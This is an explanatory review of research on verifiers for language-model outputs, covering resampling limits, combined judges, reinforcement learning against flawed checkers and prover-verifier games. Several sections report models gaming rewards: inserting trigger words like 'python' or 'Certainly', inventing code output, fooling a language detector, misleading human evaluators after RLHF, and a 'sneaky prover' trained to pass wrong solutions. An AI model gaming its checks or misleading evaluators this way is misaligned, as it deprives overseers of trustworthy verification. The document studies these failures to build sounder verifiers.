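Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak model could match a strong one if given enough attempts. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original tests as the verifier and much more extensive tests to check whether solutions were correct. For several weaker models, even the solutions that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, and no amount of resampling could close that gap. The models are outdated, but this ceiling on accuracy follows from the c/f formula and applies to any generator whose verifier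 accepts some flawed answers.

They also penalized mistakes. A correct solution earned one point, a flawed one that passed lost a set number of points, and finding nothing that passed earned zero. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. When the penalty for a flawed solution was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

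More attempts can hurt, even if we ignore the compute they use and each draw is independent of the last. The generator solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a passing solution is more likely to be flawed. An accepted answer is worth having on average only if the odds that it is correct exceed the ratio of the harm from a flawed answer to the benefit of a correct one. For B on the hard problem, those odds are 4.2 to 1, so an accepted answer would be worth using if that ratio were four, but not if it were five. A user seldom knows p for a given task, but a long run of rejections suggests that p is low, so limiting the number of attempts is a reasonable safeguard.

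Stroebl and colleagues considered false rejections less of a problem, because one can keep sampling until a correct solution passes. They thought it unclear whether a verifier ever rejects every correct solution in practice. The defective tests that language models wrote for SWE-bench suggest that one can. If a test rejects every correct repair, c is zero for that task, and resampling can only stop at a flawed repair.

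They found that flawed solutions make up a larger share of the solutions that pass when the model is weaker. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* later found that a larger share of a stronger model's flawed solutions pass, as Zhou and colleagues had seen with language models as verifiers. On HumanEval, this second share, f, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because stronger models write far fewer flawed solutions. If a weak model solves 10% of tasks and a strong one 85% (invented figures), and all correct solutions pass, then at these values of f, 88% of the weak model's passing solutions are correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's.

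Adjusting the threshold may remove the rise in f for verifiers that give a score, but this isn't possible with a fixed test suite, which has no threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 70B more often than from the 8B version. When the threshold was set separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did.

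### What happens as the threshold rises

If extra draws take little compute, a developer might raise the threshold until almost no flawed answers pass. Whether this works depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots c against f at every threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues proved in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025) that, for a given question, the accuracy of both repeated sampling and best-of-N depends only on this curve and the solve rate.

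Raising the threshold lowers both c and f, so it helps only if f falls faster. Here is an invented verifier on the same hard problem:

| Threshold | c | f | c/f | Average draws | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 3 | 14% |
| Strict | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 51 | 51% |
| Very strict | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 513 | 51% |

Going from a lenient threshold to a strict one takes many more draws but improves the answers a lot. Going from strict to very strict takes ten times as many draws and improves nothing, because c and f fall in proportion. As the threshold gets stricter, c/f approaches the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, where both rates are close to zero. That slope determines the accuracy that repeated sampling reaches with unlimited computation, but a verifier that scores some correct answers above every flawed one can reach 100% with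 a finite average number of draws.

Best-of-N has the same limit, since picking the highest of many scores works like setting a very high threshold. Dorner and colleagues show that, under weak assumptions, repeated sampling is more accurate than best-of-N for the same average amount of computation. But repeated sampling is less convenient, because the developer can control the amount of computation only through the threshold, and the draws are hard to run in parallel.

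Accuracy with few samples is a poor guide to accuracy with many. With few samples, accuracy depends on how the verifier treats its lowest-scored answers, while with many it depends on how the verifier treats its highest-scored ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that results up to a given number of samples are usually compatible with both no further improvement and eventual perfect accuracy, even if the ROC curve is concave, as it usually is. In their experiments on a grade-school mathematics question, different verifiers gave almost the same accuracy with few samples but diverged as the number of samples grew.

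This makes it hard to predict how reliable a verifier will be, because a test with a few hundred flawed answers would probably contain none that pass the very strict threshold above.

A single summary number can't replace the curve. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, write the shortfall of repeated sampling in terms of Youden's index, c − f. If nothing limits how far the selected answers may depart from the generator's usual ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

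(1 − p)(1 − p(c − f)/s),

where s is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. At a given s, a higher index means fewer errors. But s differs between verifiers. A's index is 0.23, and a verifier with a c of 0.24 and an f of 0.01 has the same index. On the hard problem, 56% of the second verifier's accepted answers are correct, compared with 6% of A's. Balanced accuracy would also rate the two as equal, so it is a poor guide to choosing a verifier for repeated sampling.

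### Combining many weak verifiers

Combining verifiers that make different mistakes can make the highest scores more reliable. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, a system that uses 33 reward models and language-model judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. A plain average of their scores was a weak baseline because the success rates of individual verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points. Weighting the verifiers by accuracy raised the share of questions for which the selected answer was correct by up to 11.2 points, but learning the weights this way required a lot of labelled data.

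Weaver needs labels for only about 1% of the questions. It first puts the verifiers' scores on a common scale and drops verifiers that seem uninformative. It then estimates each remaining verifier's accuracy from how often pairs agree. This works if the verifiers' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct, since two verifiers would then agree often only if both tend to be right.

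With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, the answers Weaver chose were correct 87.7% of the time on average across mathematics and reasoning tasks. This was 14.5 percentage points better than taking the model's first answer and about the same as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model with 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score. It kept 98.7% of the full system's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

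These are large gains from verifiers that are individually poor. The experiments measure how often the top-scored answer is right at the sample sizes tested, so they don't show where accuracy would level off. With more samples, more wrong answers could get the top score, and the result depends increasingly on the few that most of the verifiers score highly.

Language-model judges often accept the same wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reanalysed data released by the Weaver team, including eight judges' verdicts on mathematics answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had independently accepted wrong answers at the average rate of 50.7%, the share would have been about 15%. *Checking the Checkers* cites another study in which nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

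Shared errors limit how much a majority vote helps. In the mathematics data, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. The majority of nine such calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, so the ratio of the two rates, c/f, fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. But on graduate-level science questions, the majority of nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones than a single call did. With 64 samples per question, this raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

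The combined Weaver score showed the opposite pattern in the same analysis, which used the older Llama 3.1 70B as the generator. On mathematics, picking the highest-scoring answer out of 4 to 64 gave 86% to 93% accuracy, well above the judges' accuracy. On the science questions, it gave about 43%, less than a single call to a judge. A method that selects well on one kind of problem may therefore need testing again on other kinds.

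### A learned verifier and an execution check

*Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a small September 2026 preprint by two authors, compares verifiers as the number of sampled outputs, N, grows. It begins with a model in which the verifier's score and the output's true quality are both normally distributed, with correlation ρ. The expected quality of the highest-scored output, measured in standard deviations above the average, is ρ times what a perfect verifier would achieve with the same N. With ρ = 0.5, choosing among 16 outputs is about as good as choosing among three with a perfect verifier. In this model, a weak verifier wastes most of the extra samples, but more samples never make the choice worse.

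The preprint's first experiment gave a less favourable result. The task was to find a hidden program made of four simple operations on whole numbers, such as doubling or squaring. One verifier ran each candidate on eight examples and counted the correct results. The other, a simple regression trained on 1,000 random programs per task, predicted this count from the operations and pairs of operations in the program. Over 60 tasks, a random candidate got 7.9% of the examples right. With 2,048 candidates, the execution check picked programs that got 83% right. The learned verifier's picks improved until there were about 512 candidates and then fell to 10% right, while the scores it gave them kept rising.

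The execution check succeeds because the experiment defines quality as the result of that check. The learned verifier's decline is more informative. It probably occurs because a large pool contains unusual programs, unlike any in the training data, for which the regression predicts a high score. The learned verifier's picks at N = 2,048 were still slightly better than random ones.

The decline didn't recur in the paper's larger experiment, which had about ten billion possible programs and criteria fixed beforehand. The weak verifier's picks levelled off at about 19% from N = 256, with no significant fall by N = 4,096. A stronger learned verifier's picks kept improving over the whole range, from 6% to 36%. But both verifiers fell further behind the execution check as N grew. At N = 4,096, the weak verifier's picks were 32% as good as the execution check's, and the stronger verifier's were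 59% as good.

The authors also tested language models on real programming tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote up to 48 solutions per task, then Haiku and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged them without running the code. On 60 MBPP tasks where the solutions differed in quality, Haiku's top picks were 84% as good as the best available when it chose between two solutions, and 73% as good when it chose among 32. Sonnet's figure fell only from 86% to 82%, which could be due to chance. Both judges had far fewer samples to choose from than the learned verifiers did, so we can't tell whether Sonnet's picks would stay as good with thousands.

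None of the solutions came from a generator trying to deceive. Yet on 13% of the tasks that could show the effect, at least one of the 32 solutions scored 0.8 or higher with the weak judge but passed at most a fifth of the tests. The authors found these solutions by comparing scores with test results, so the judge would not necessarily have ranked them first, but a selection process could still have found them.

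If the problem lies in the outputs a verifier scores highest, it makes sense to check those first. In the small program experiment, retraining the learned verifier on 150 of its own top choices, labelled by execution, improved it more than retraining on 1,500 labelled random programs. The larger experiment gave a similar result with 300 labels against 3,000. On real code the advantage disappeared. The proposed explanation is that the verifier there was too weak for labels on its top choices to be informative.

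## Experiments that train a generator against its verifier

Unlike choosing among outputs, training changes the generator so that, over hundreds or thousands of steps, it produces more of what the verifier accepts. This can shift the verifier's error rates, as it did for the code reviewer. The size of the shift depends mostly on whether the verifier's errors follow a pattern that the generator can reproduce.

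### From a verdict to a training signal

Many language models now learn mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier's verdicts serve as the reward. In a common version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each step works as follows:

1. The generator writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it.
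3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the generator writes eight functions and the reviewer accepts three. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each accepted function has an advantage of +1.29 and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.77. If an accepted function mishandles text encodings, it gets the same +1.29 as the correct ones. If the reviewer accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the problem. The same weights produce the answers to every other problem, so anything the accepted functions have in common may also become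 more likely in those answers.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the problem or on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

Two verifiers can have the same c and f in a test before training, yet differ in how easily a generator can exploit them. For example, both might accept every correct answer and 10% of flawed ones. If one accepts flawed answers at random, the generator can raise its chance of acceptance only by being correct more often. The other might accept a flawed answer whenever it contains a certain phrase, which 10% of flawed answers happen to contain before training. Using the phrase then guarantees acceptance, just as being correct does, and is probably easier to learn. As more flawed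 answers contain the phrase, f rises from 10% towards 100%.

A generator can learn to exploit a phrase that the verifier wrongly accepts only if it already uses the phrase sometimes, because training can only reinforce what the generator samples. *Checking the Checkers* therefore calls a systematic false acceptance exploitable if the generator can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Across the 58 studies in the survey, random errors mostly slowed learning, while exploitable errors stalled it or destroyed abilities the generator already had. Systematic errors that the generator couldn't exploit did limited or gradual damage.

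### Youden's index and random errors

With random errors, a correct answer earns an average reward of c and a flawed one earns f. The signal in favour of being correct is therefore proportional to the difference, which is Youden's index:

J = c − f.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for GRPO. In their simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of flawed answer, the solve rate p on a problem changes at the rate

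η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is between 0 and 1, everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, the solve rate rises towards 1. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and the solve rate has no tendency to rise or fall. If J is negative, the verifier accepts flawed answers more often than correct ones, and the solve rate falls towards 0. The formula also gives zero when p is zero, because a generator that never solves a problem gives training nothing to reinforce.

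By this analysis, even a poor verifier can train a good generator. Verifier A from the earlier example has a J of only 0.23, and using it to filter answers to a hard problem raised the share of correct answers only from 5% to 6%. Training in effect applies the filter repeatedly. If each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by c/f, or 1.31, the solve rate is 92% after 20 rounds. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result.

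They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming problems. A test suite supplied the true verdicts, and the researchers flipped some of them at random to get the c and f they wanted. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training, and these shares afterwards:

| J | c | f | Solve rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
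| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |

Performance changed in the predicted directions, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues leave open whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one, since the runs were too short to tell.

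At J = 0.3, the verifier that only made false rejections trained a better model than the one that only made false acceptances. Rad and colleagues take this as a sign that false acceptances are more dangerous, and say their convergence rates support this view. But those rates seem to support the opposite conclusion, because late in training the share of flawed answers shrinks like 1/t² if the verifier never rejects correct answers, and only like 1/t if it sometimes does.

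The factor 1/σ in their formula is another possible explanation. On a problem with a solve rate of 13%, it makes learning more than twice as fast with the false rejections as with the false acceptances, or about a quarter faster after allowing for the groups of eight answers they used. Above a solve rate of 50%, learning is faster with the false acceptances. Which kind of random error does more harm may therefore depend on how hard the problems are for the generator, and a difference of 1.4 points on one small model is too little evidence to settle the question.

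"Rate, not fate" has other limits. Many developers add a penalty for moving far from the original model. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, this penalty makes the solve rate settle at a level that depends on J, so longer training doesn't fully make up for noise. Models also differ in how well they tolerate noise, which J doesn't capture. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

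### When the generator can reproduce the error

Egashira and colleagues added random and systematic errors to a verifier for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose correct answers a computer can calculate. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps and tested them on 500 new problems. The table gives pass@1, the share of single attempts that were correct. Before training, pass@1 was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

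| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

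The two words had such different effects because the models learned to write different things with them. With "Certainly", the models started with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. The verifier soon accepted almost everything, so the answers in a group all got the same reward and learning stalled. With "python", the models wrote code they couldn't run and then made up its output.

J doesn't account for the "python" result. The verifier accepted every correct answer, so c was 1 and J could never fall below zero, yet Qwen ended far below where it started. The formula for random errors assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any flawed answer. Here, it accepted every answer containing "python" and accepted other answers only if they were correct, which at first was about one in five. Using the word was therefore a quick way to get more answers accepted, and it came with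 worse arithmetic.

To find out which patterns do damage, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a certain three-word phrase. The result depended on how common the phrase was at the start and whether answers containing it were correct more or less often than the model's other answers. Common phrases associated with worse answers led to collapse. Phrases associated with better answers mostly led to a plateau. Rare phrases associated with worse answers tended to disappear, and training went on almost normally. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start, and the model ended up repeating its instructions and solving 2% of the problems. "Let me verify" was about as strongly linked to worse answers but appeared in only 5.9% of answers at the start, and the model ended up solving 89% of the problems.

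A verifier's overall false acceptance rate at the start of training didn't predict how much harm it would do. Verifiers that accepted wrong answers only if they were slightly too high, or only if they were slightly too low, made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted both. They still trained worse models, probably because they pushed the models steadily in one direction.

Making a verifier's error less consistent can keep models from exploiting it. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit the error, and training was close to normal. This may be because correct answers always passed, so once the models could solve more than half of the problems, relying on the word earned less reward than trying to solve them.

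Egashira and colleagues also replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to mostly remove the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the flawed verifier usually ended up accepting nearly everything, because the models had learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. Its acceptance was therefore no longer evidence that the models were good, even though they were good by the end of training.

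The same patterns appeared with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. However, the researchers chose the errors themselves and made each one work on every problem, and such errors may be rare in practice.

### Errors in real checkers and tests

*Checking the Checkers* describes some cases in which the verifier already had errors. In one, models had to find the rule behind a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the labels were correct. After training, models often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In another, a weak model judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that it should not have credited grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Attackers can get many model judges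 to accept empty or meaningless answers, and some generators found such answers on their own during training.

Leaky tests don't always do this kind of damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short programming tasks from MBPP. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five otherwise identical runs used a stricter suite of about 105 tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps. The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but their solve rate on 292 new tasks was only 0.20 points lower. The 95% upper bound on that loss was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for calling it small.

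False acceptances didn't become more common either. Of the answers that passed the original tests, 14.5% failed the stricter ones in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Two other small models gave similar results, and the share of false acceptances still hadn't grown after 800 steps.

Zhang also went through all 2,821 of these apparent false acceptances from the main model. Only about 48% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. In the others, the failures came from the stricter tests, their inputs, differences in convention or limits on running time. Counting every failure on the stricter suite as a flaw would have given a false acceptance rate about twice the true one.

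These results probably differ from Egashira and colleagues' because these errors were specific to individual tasks. A wrong program that passes three tests on one task is usually no use on another, whereas "Certainly" worked on every sum. Where the model could write correct programs, it also gained nothing by switching to flawed ones, because both earned the same reward. The pressure towards flawed code came mostly from groups in which every accepted program was flawed, which made up about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program.

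This is good evidence that three weak tests needn't ruin a short training run with a small model. If the tests share a gap, such as never including very large inputs, a stronger model might learn to write code that works only within those limits. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. In an exploratory analysis, the main model improved slightly less on new tasks with leaky tests, but this pattern didn't clearly appear in the other two models.

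### What false rejections cost

Checkers that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which may, for example, use a different notation. In one audit that *Checking the Checkers* cites, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Such false rejections slowed early learning, and the trained model ended with an average score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers corrected them.

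The repair, called TinyV, is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that gives a second opinion whenever the rule-based checker rejects an answer. It improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer. But a second opinion that can only turn rejections into acceptances can't lower the false acceptance rate. If the rule-based checker accepts a share f₁ of flawed answers, and TinyV accepts a share f₂ of the flawed ones it sees, together they accept

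f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂.

Rule-based checkers for mathematics accept very few flawed answers, so nearly all false acceptances come from TinyV, whose own false acceptance rate is unreported. If TinyV has a weakness, a generator can exploit it by writing answers that the rules reject. The gain in accuracy shows that this wasn't a serious problem in the researchers' training runs.

A generator can sometimes learn to avoid false rejections. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first was almost all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual, but with a delay. OLMo instead filled its answers with repeated English words, which misled the program that detected the language. A low c before training can therefore understate how complete the verifier is, because the generator can learn how to get correct work accepted.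 But if the verifier rejects everything on some topic, the generator learns nothing about that topic.

The generator can't avoid random false rejections in this way, and they can do more harm than false acceptances. OLMo reached 80.0% when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random, compared with 87.4% when the verifier accepted half of its wrong answers. This is the opposite of Rad and colleagues' result. It partly fits their formula, which predicts that false acceptances do less harm above a solve rate of 50%, because OLMo was soon solving most of the problems. But Qwen also solved most of them and did slightly better with the false rejections, so something else must also matter.

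### Verifiers that score too high or too low

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers that overrate answers with verifiers that underrate them. It uses a setting where a program can compute every answer's true score. In this setting, an access policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can list every minimal set of features that guarantees a given decision. A language model explains each decision by naming the features behind it, and the explanation's true score is high if it names the features that matter and few others.

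The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact score and against several degraded versions of it. On 96 decisions from policies outside the training set, the model scored 0.731 before training and averaged 0.871 after training on the exact score.

One degraded verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to guarantee the decision. Naming extra features never lowers the score under this check, so the model learned to name almost all of them. In one run, the model's true score fell to 0.667 while the verifier's score was 0.940. In a second run, the true score fell to 0.639. Another verifier checked only whether the model stated the right decision. Nearly every explanation passed, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no signal, and the true score ended at 0.714.

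Before comparing the results, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. They then looked at the damage, meaning how far the final true score fell short of the score after exact training. It roughly followed

damage ≈ β · s · u,

where s is the share of pairs that the verifier ranked wrongly and u is the share of training steps that gave any signal. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. Ranking errors thus did 2.3 times as much damage when the verifier erred upward. The researchers' explanation is that upward errors reward a bad habit that the model can pick up, whereas downward errors mislabel good answers and waste some of the signal.

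A verifier that scores too low can still do as much harm in total if it ranks outputs badly enough. One verifier was wrong 30% of the time about whether the model had named each feature. It underrated the explanations on average, and the true score still fell to 0.641.

On a second implementation, the verifier that ignored extra features did some damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven the damage was clearly more than chance would explain. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, down from 0.218 in the original, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounts for the difference. Upward errors were again worse, by a factor of 3.2 (95% interval 1.0 to 10.5). The results therefore support the direction of the effects better than their size.

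The level of a verifier's scores can also mislead about whether a generator will exploit it. At the start of training, a language model judge gave explanations a score of 0.884 when it should have been 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the generator to exploit the judge. But the judge ranked most explanations correctly, and the trained generator scored 0.865, about the same as after training with exact scores. This was a single run, but the result makes sense because GRPO compares answers within a group, so a constant bonus cancels out.

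### Human evaluators and stronger generators

Training a model against human evaluators can also lead them to accept more wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers have long used to train chatbots on people's preferences. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After training, the models convinced people more often but weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming tasks, although nobody had intended the models to mislead.

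The models in that study are old, and reviewers with more time or AI assistance might do better. The studies in *Checking the Checkers* use automated rewards, so they don't show whether the effect is as large for current models and more careful reviewers. But the effect is what one would expect if people share blind spots, like the one the reviewer of customer-list functions had for encoding bugs.

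*The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper about training coding agents, claims more generally that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". It argues that people never fully state what they want, so every verifier checks only a stand-in for it, and training widens the gap between the two. The paper concludes that developers have to keep improving the verifier along with the generator. It also reports that carefully designed verifiers can suppress exploitation of this gap.

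Some of the experiments support the idea that stronger generators are more of a threat. In Arunkumar and colleagues' second implementation, Phi-3.5-mini did little to exploit the flawed verifier when its starting score was 0.672. More preparatory training raised the starting score to 0.764, and the damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087. *Checking the Checkers* likewise notes that a generator can't exploit a trigger it is too weak to produce.

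But the claim is too strong if it covers every task. A program that computes the right answer to a sum will reward correct arithmetic however capable the generator becomes. The claim is more plausible for tasks like building a website, where no one can write down everything a good result requires. Even there, a fixed verifier may last through a given training run, as Zhang's leaky tests did. Developers can also train the verifier alongside the generator, though the verifier may not keep up with it.

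### What a test before training can predict

A verifier's accuracy before training roughly predicts whether it will help. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the generator worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. But a more accurate verifier doesn't reliably produce a better generator. One verifier was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on fixed answers but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study, training with a checklist judge produced better models than training with more accurate specialised reward models. Generators also learned to exploit a reward model that had withstood deliberate attacks before training.

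More detailed tests do better. Zhang took 16 answers per task from the untrained model and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed stricter ones. This count predicted fairly well which tasks would produce false acceptances during training (rank correlation 0.80). Arunkumar and colleagues used their ranking test and a short trial run to predict, mostly correctly, whether a verifier would invite exploitation, stop giving a signal or do no harm. In both cases, the researchers had a better verifier to compare with, which overseers won't have for the tasks they find hardest to judge.

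Knowing whether a verifier's errors are random also helps. If they are, its c and f stay the same throughout training, so a test beforehand can measure them directly. But errors are seldom random when the verifier is a fixed test suite or a language model with consistent biases.

Rare flaws that a fixed collection can miss also have many chances to appear during training. Egashira and colleagues generated 128,000 answers over 500 steps, enough for a pattern that occurs in one answer out of 10,000 to appear about 13 times. The generator might not learn the pattern, since rare phrases that went with poor answers tended to disappear, but a low f before training doesn't rule out that it will.

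*Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring both error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training. If f has risen, the generator has probably found a weakness in the verifier. If it hasn't, that is mildly reassuring about this generator, but another run might still find one. In one experiment the survey cites, a generator collapsed in five of ten training runs that used the same judge and differed only in their random seed.

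## Experiments with provers trained to mislead the verifier

No experiment can try every generator, so the closest test of soundness is to train one to find flawed outputs that the verifier accepts, then measure how often it succeeds. Ordinary training against a verifier is a weaker test because it rewards any output that passes, so the generator can often do best by being correct. A prover rewarded only when a wrong answer passes can't earn reward by being correct.

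### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained such a prover as half of a larger scheme at OpenAI. They wanted a language model to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker checker could follow, a property they call legibility. The prover was a large model from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was a much smaller model with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute in the main experiment. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the known one.

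A single model played two provers, and the prompt told it which. The helpful prover's task was to write correct solutions that the verifier would score highly. The "sneaky" prover's task was to write wrong solutions that the verifier would score highly. Each round went as follows:

1. The researchers trained the verifier on half of the problems to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The solutions came from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with as many correct as wrong.
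2. They trained the prover against this verifier on the other half of the problems, using reinforcement learning and assigning the two roles at random.
3. They added the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data, and started the next round with both models back at their original weights.

The verifier therefore improved from round to round only because it learned from a wider collection of solutions, including the latest deceptions.

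To calculate the reward, the researchers took a batch of solutions to one problem and subtracted the batch's average verifier score from each score. A solution above the average earned the difference if it fitted the prover's role and lost the same amount if it didn't. Any other solution got −1. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
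|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | +1.75 | +1.75 | −1.75 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | +0.75 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct | −1.5 | −1.75 | −1 | −1 |

Another experiment used a stricter reward, which gave the verifier's score to every solution that fitted the prover's role and a fixed penalty to every other solution. This worked less well, probably because the two provers quickly developed different writing styles. A verifier can then tell wrong solutions from correct ones by their style, without learning to spot mistakes. Throughout training with the stricter reward, a very small classifier could tell which prover had written a solution, whereas with the main reward it did little better than chance by the last round.

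### The equilibrium theorem

Kirchner and colleagues define completeness and soundness for a verifier whose scores run from 0 to 1. Completeness means the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier gives each solution a 1. Soundness means the verifier gives a 0 to every wrong solution by any prover from the same model family. This definition of completeness is stricter than the one in interactive proofs, because the prover also has to solve every problem.

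They prove that in an idealised game, both properties hold exactly when the players are at a "verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium". In such an equilibrium, the verifier commits to a strategy first, knowing that the provers will then respond as well as they can. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- A prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, and every problem has at least one correct and one wrong solution.
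- The verifier's loss is zero only if it gives a 1 to every correct solution it receives and a 0 to every wrong one.
- A prover always earns more for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, it earns more for a higher score.

Soundness follows because if the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above 0, the sneaky prover would submit that solution, or a wrong one with a higher score, and the verifier would incur a loss. A verifier that scores everything correctly has no loss, so a verifier that moves first would choose a strategy without this weakness. Completeness follows because the helpful prover always gets more reward for being correct, and the verifier avoids a loss only by giving the helpful prover's solution a score of 1. The verifier may still reject every other correct solution.

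The theorem doesn't establish whether training reaches such an equilibrium. Real language models can't represent every function from problems to solutions, and reinforcement learning won't find every weakness in a verifier. The theorem also puts no limit on the verifier's abilities. A verifier that solved every problem itself would satisfy it, but a small model may have no strategy that satisfies it. The reward that worked best breaks the third assumption, since it can give the helpful prover more for a convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing correct one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore aim for a helpful prover that usually succeeds and a verifier that seldom accepts wrong solutions found by a limited search.

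### How long it took to fool the verifier

In each of the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones, but it needed more training steps each time. Sharing weights with the helpful prover might have held it back, so the researchers also trained separate attackers. They rewarded two kinds for writing solutions that were convincing and wrong, and counted them as successful once 95% of their solutions were wrong and scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. They rewarded a third kind for the verifier's score alone, and counted it as successful once fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct.

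Attackers generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the initial round, no attack on verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size succeeded within 8,000 steps, but two of the three attacks on verifiers a thousandth of its size kept succeeding until round 4.

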